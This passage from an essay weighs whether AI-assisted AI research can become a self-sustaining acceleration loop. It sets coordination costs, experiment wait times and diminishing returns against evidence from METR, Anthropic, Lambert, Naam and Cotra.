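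Coordination takes more effort as the number of workers grows. Cotra remarks that ten people never get ten times as much done as one, and therefore compares AI's help to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. A company that instead adds thousands of separate agents has to coordinate them. Lambert expects more agents to repeat more work, and in Prime Intellect's experiment nearly all the models found the same ideas. Part of the coordination is human work not yet automated, and agents can take over much of the record-keeping and task-tracking, but the duplicated effort may remain.

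People can also lose track of their own work when agents do most of it. One Anthropic employee described having days when everything breaks for no clear reason and they no longer know what they have been doing.

Researchers also have to wait for experiments to run. Writing the code for an idea once took Anthropic's researchers a day or two, so they left some experiments undone. With AI's help they now try many more, as one of them told METR, according to Brinsa. Suppose an idea took two days to implement and five days to run. If AI cuts the two days to an hour, the result arrives after about five days instead of seven. With enough chips, the researcher can test many ideas at once, but an experiment that depends on the first result still has to wait for it.

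The same applies to the largest training runs, although more chips and better algorithms can shorten them. Waiting is therefore partly a compute limit. The rest of the wait comes from steps that must be done in order, however many AI researchers there are.

### Do the returns diminish?

Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to AI research but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. A runaway loop would need models that can keep improving their successors, bigger improvements in each generation than in the last, and no loss of efficiency. Lambert thinks friction will prevent all three conditions from being met and calls the result "lossy self-improvement".

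Lambert's main example is that automated research is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one number, as in autoresearch, but the best human researchers get many ideas to work together. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially in achieving it without making the model worse at other things. Lambert also cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Allen's evidence included a decline in patents per person since 1900, which is weak evidence about research by machines that are themselves improving.

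Anthropic takes the opposite view of its own discoveries. It says that its compute multipliers, the improvements that get more capability from the same compute, "stack", and that each new one makes the earlier ones more valuable (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic has an interest in this claim, since the passage presents the multipliers as a competitive advantage. METR did not find strong diminishing returns, which is better support, though most of its evidence is redacted.

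METR's result is also consistent with Lambert's view, because it concerns well-specified tasks, at which Lambert already expected AI to do well. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Better measurements will be hard to get. Models increasingly get near-perfect scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the research skills of public models are becoming harder to measure too.

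The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam argues that progress at a constant pace already takes exponentially more resources, that ideas are getting harder to find, and that laboratories may need better AI just to maintain their present speed. That last point would explain how Google DeepMind could rely heavily on AI and still see no acceleration.

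By Cunningham and colleagues' central figures, the loop is too weak by a factor of only about 1.7. Their calculation assumes that AI makes researchers four times as productive. Using the 1.4 to 2 times from METR's survey instead would raise the shortfall to a factor of roughly four to seven. Whether the loop is nearly strong enough or far too weak may therefore depend largely on how much AI raises researchers' productivity, which nobody has measured well.

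Naam also wrote in September, six weeks before METR's assessment appeared, that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. The assessment weakens the case that nothing has changed, but a doubled pace is not the same as a self-sustaining one. Anthropic's compute was growing throughout, and Cotra's reasoning implies that AI's help must keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. If that help increases fast enough, the acceleration will compound, and Cotra's simplest extrapolation then reaches superintelligence within a year. Otherwise, the pace will fall back toward the old one.

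Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is undecided and thinks people will have to wait and see. Naam asks for better data, some of which evidently exists in the redacted parts of METR's assessment. The estimates of algorithmic progress there could help show whether extra research labor still produces as much as it did a year ago.
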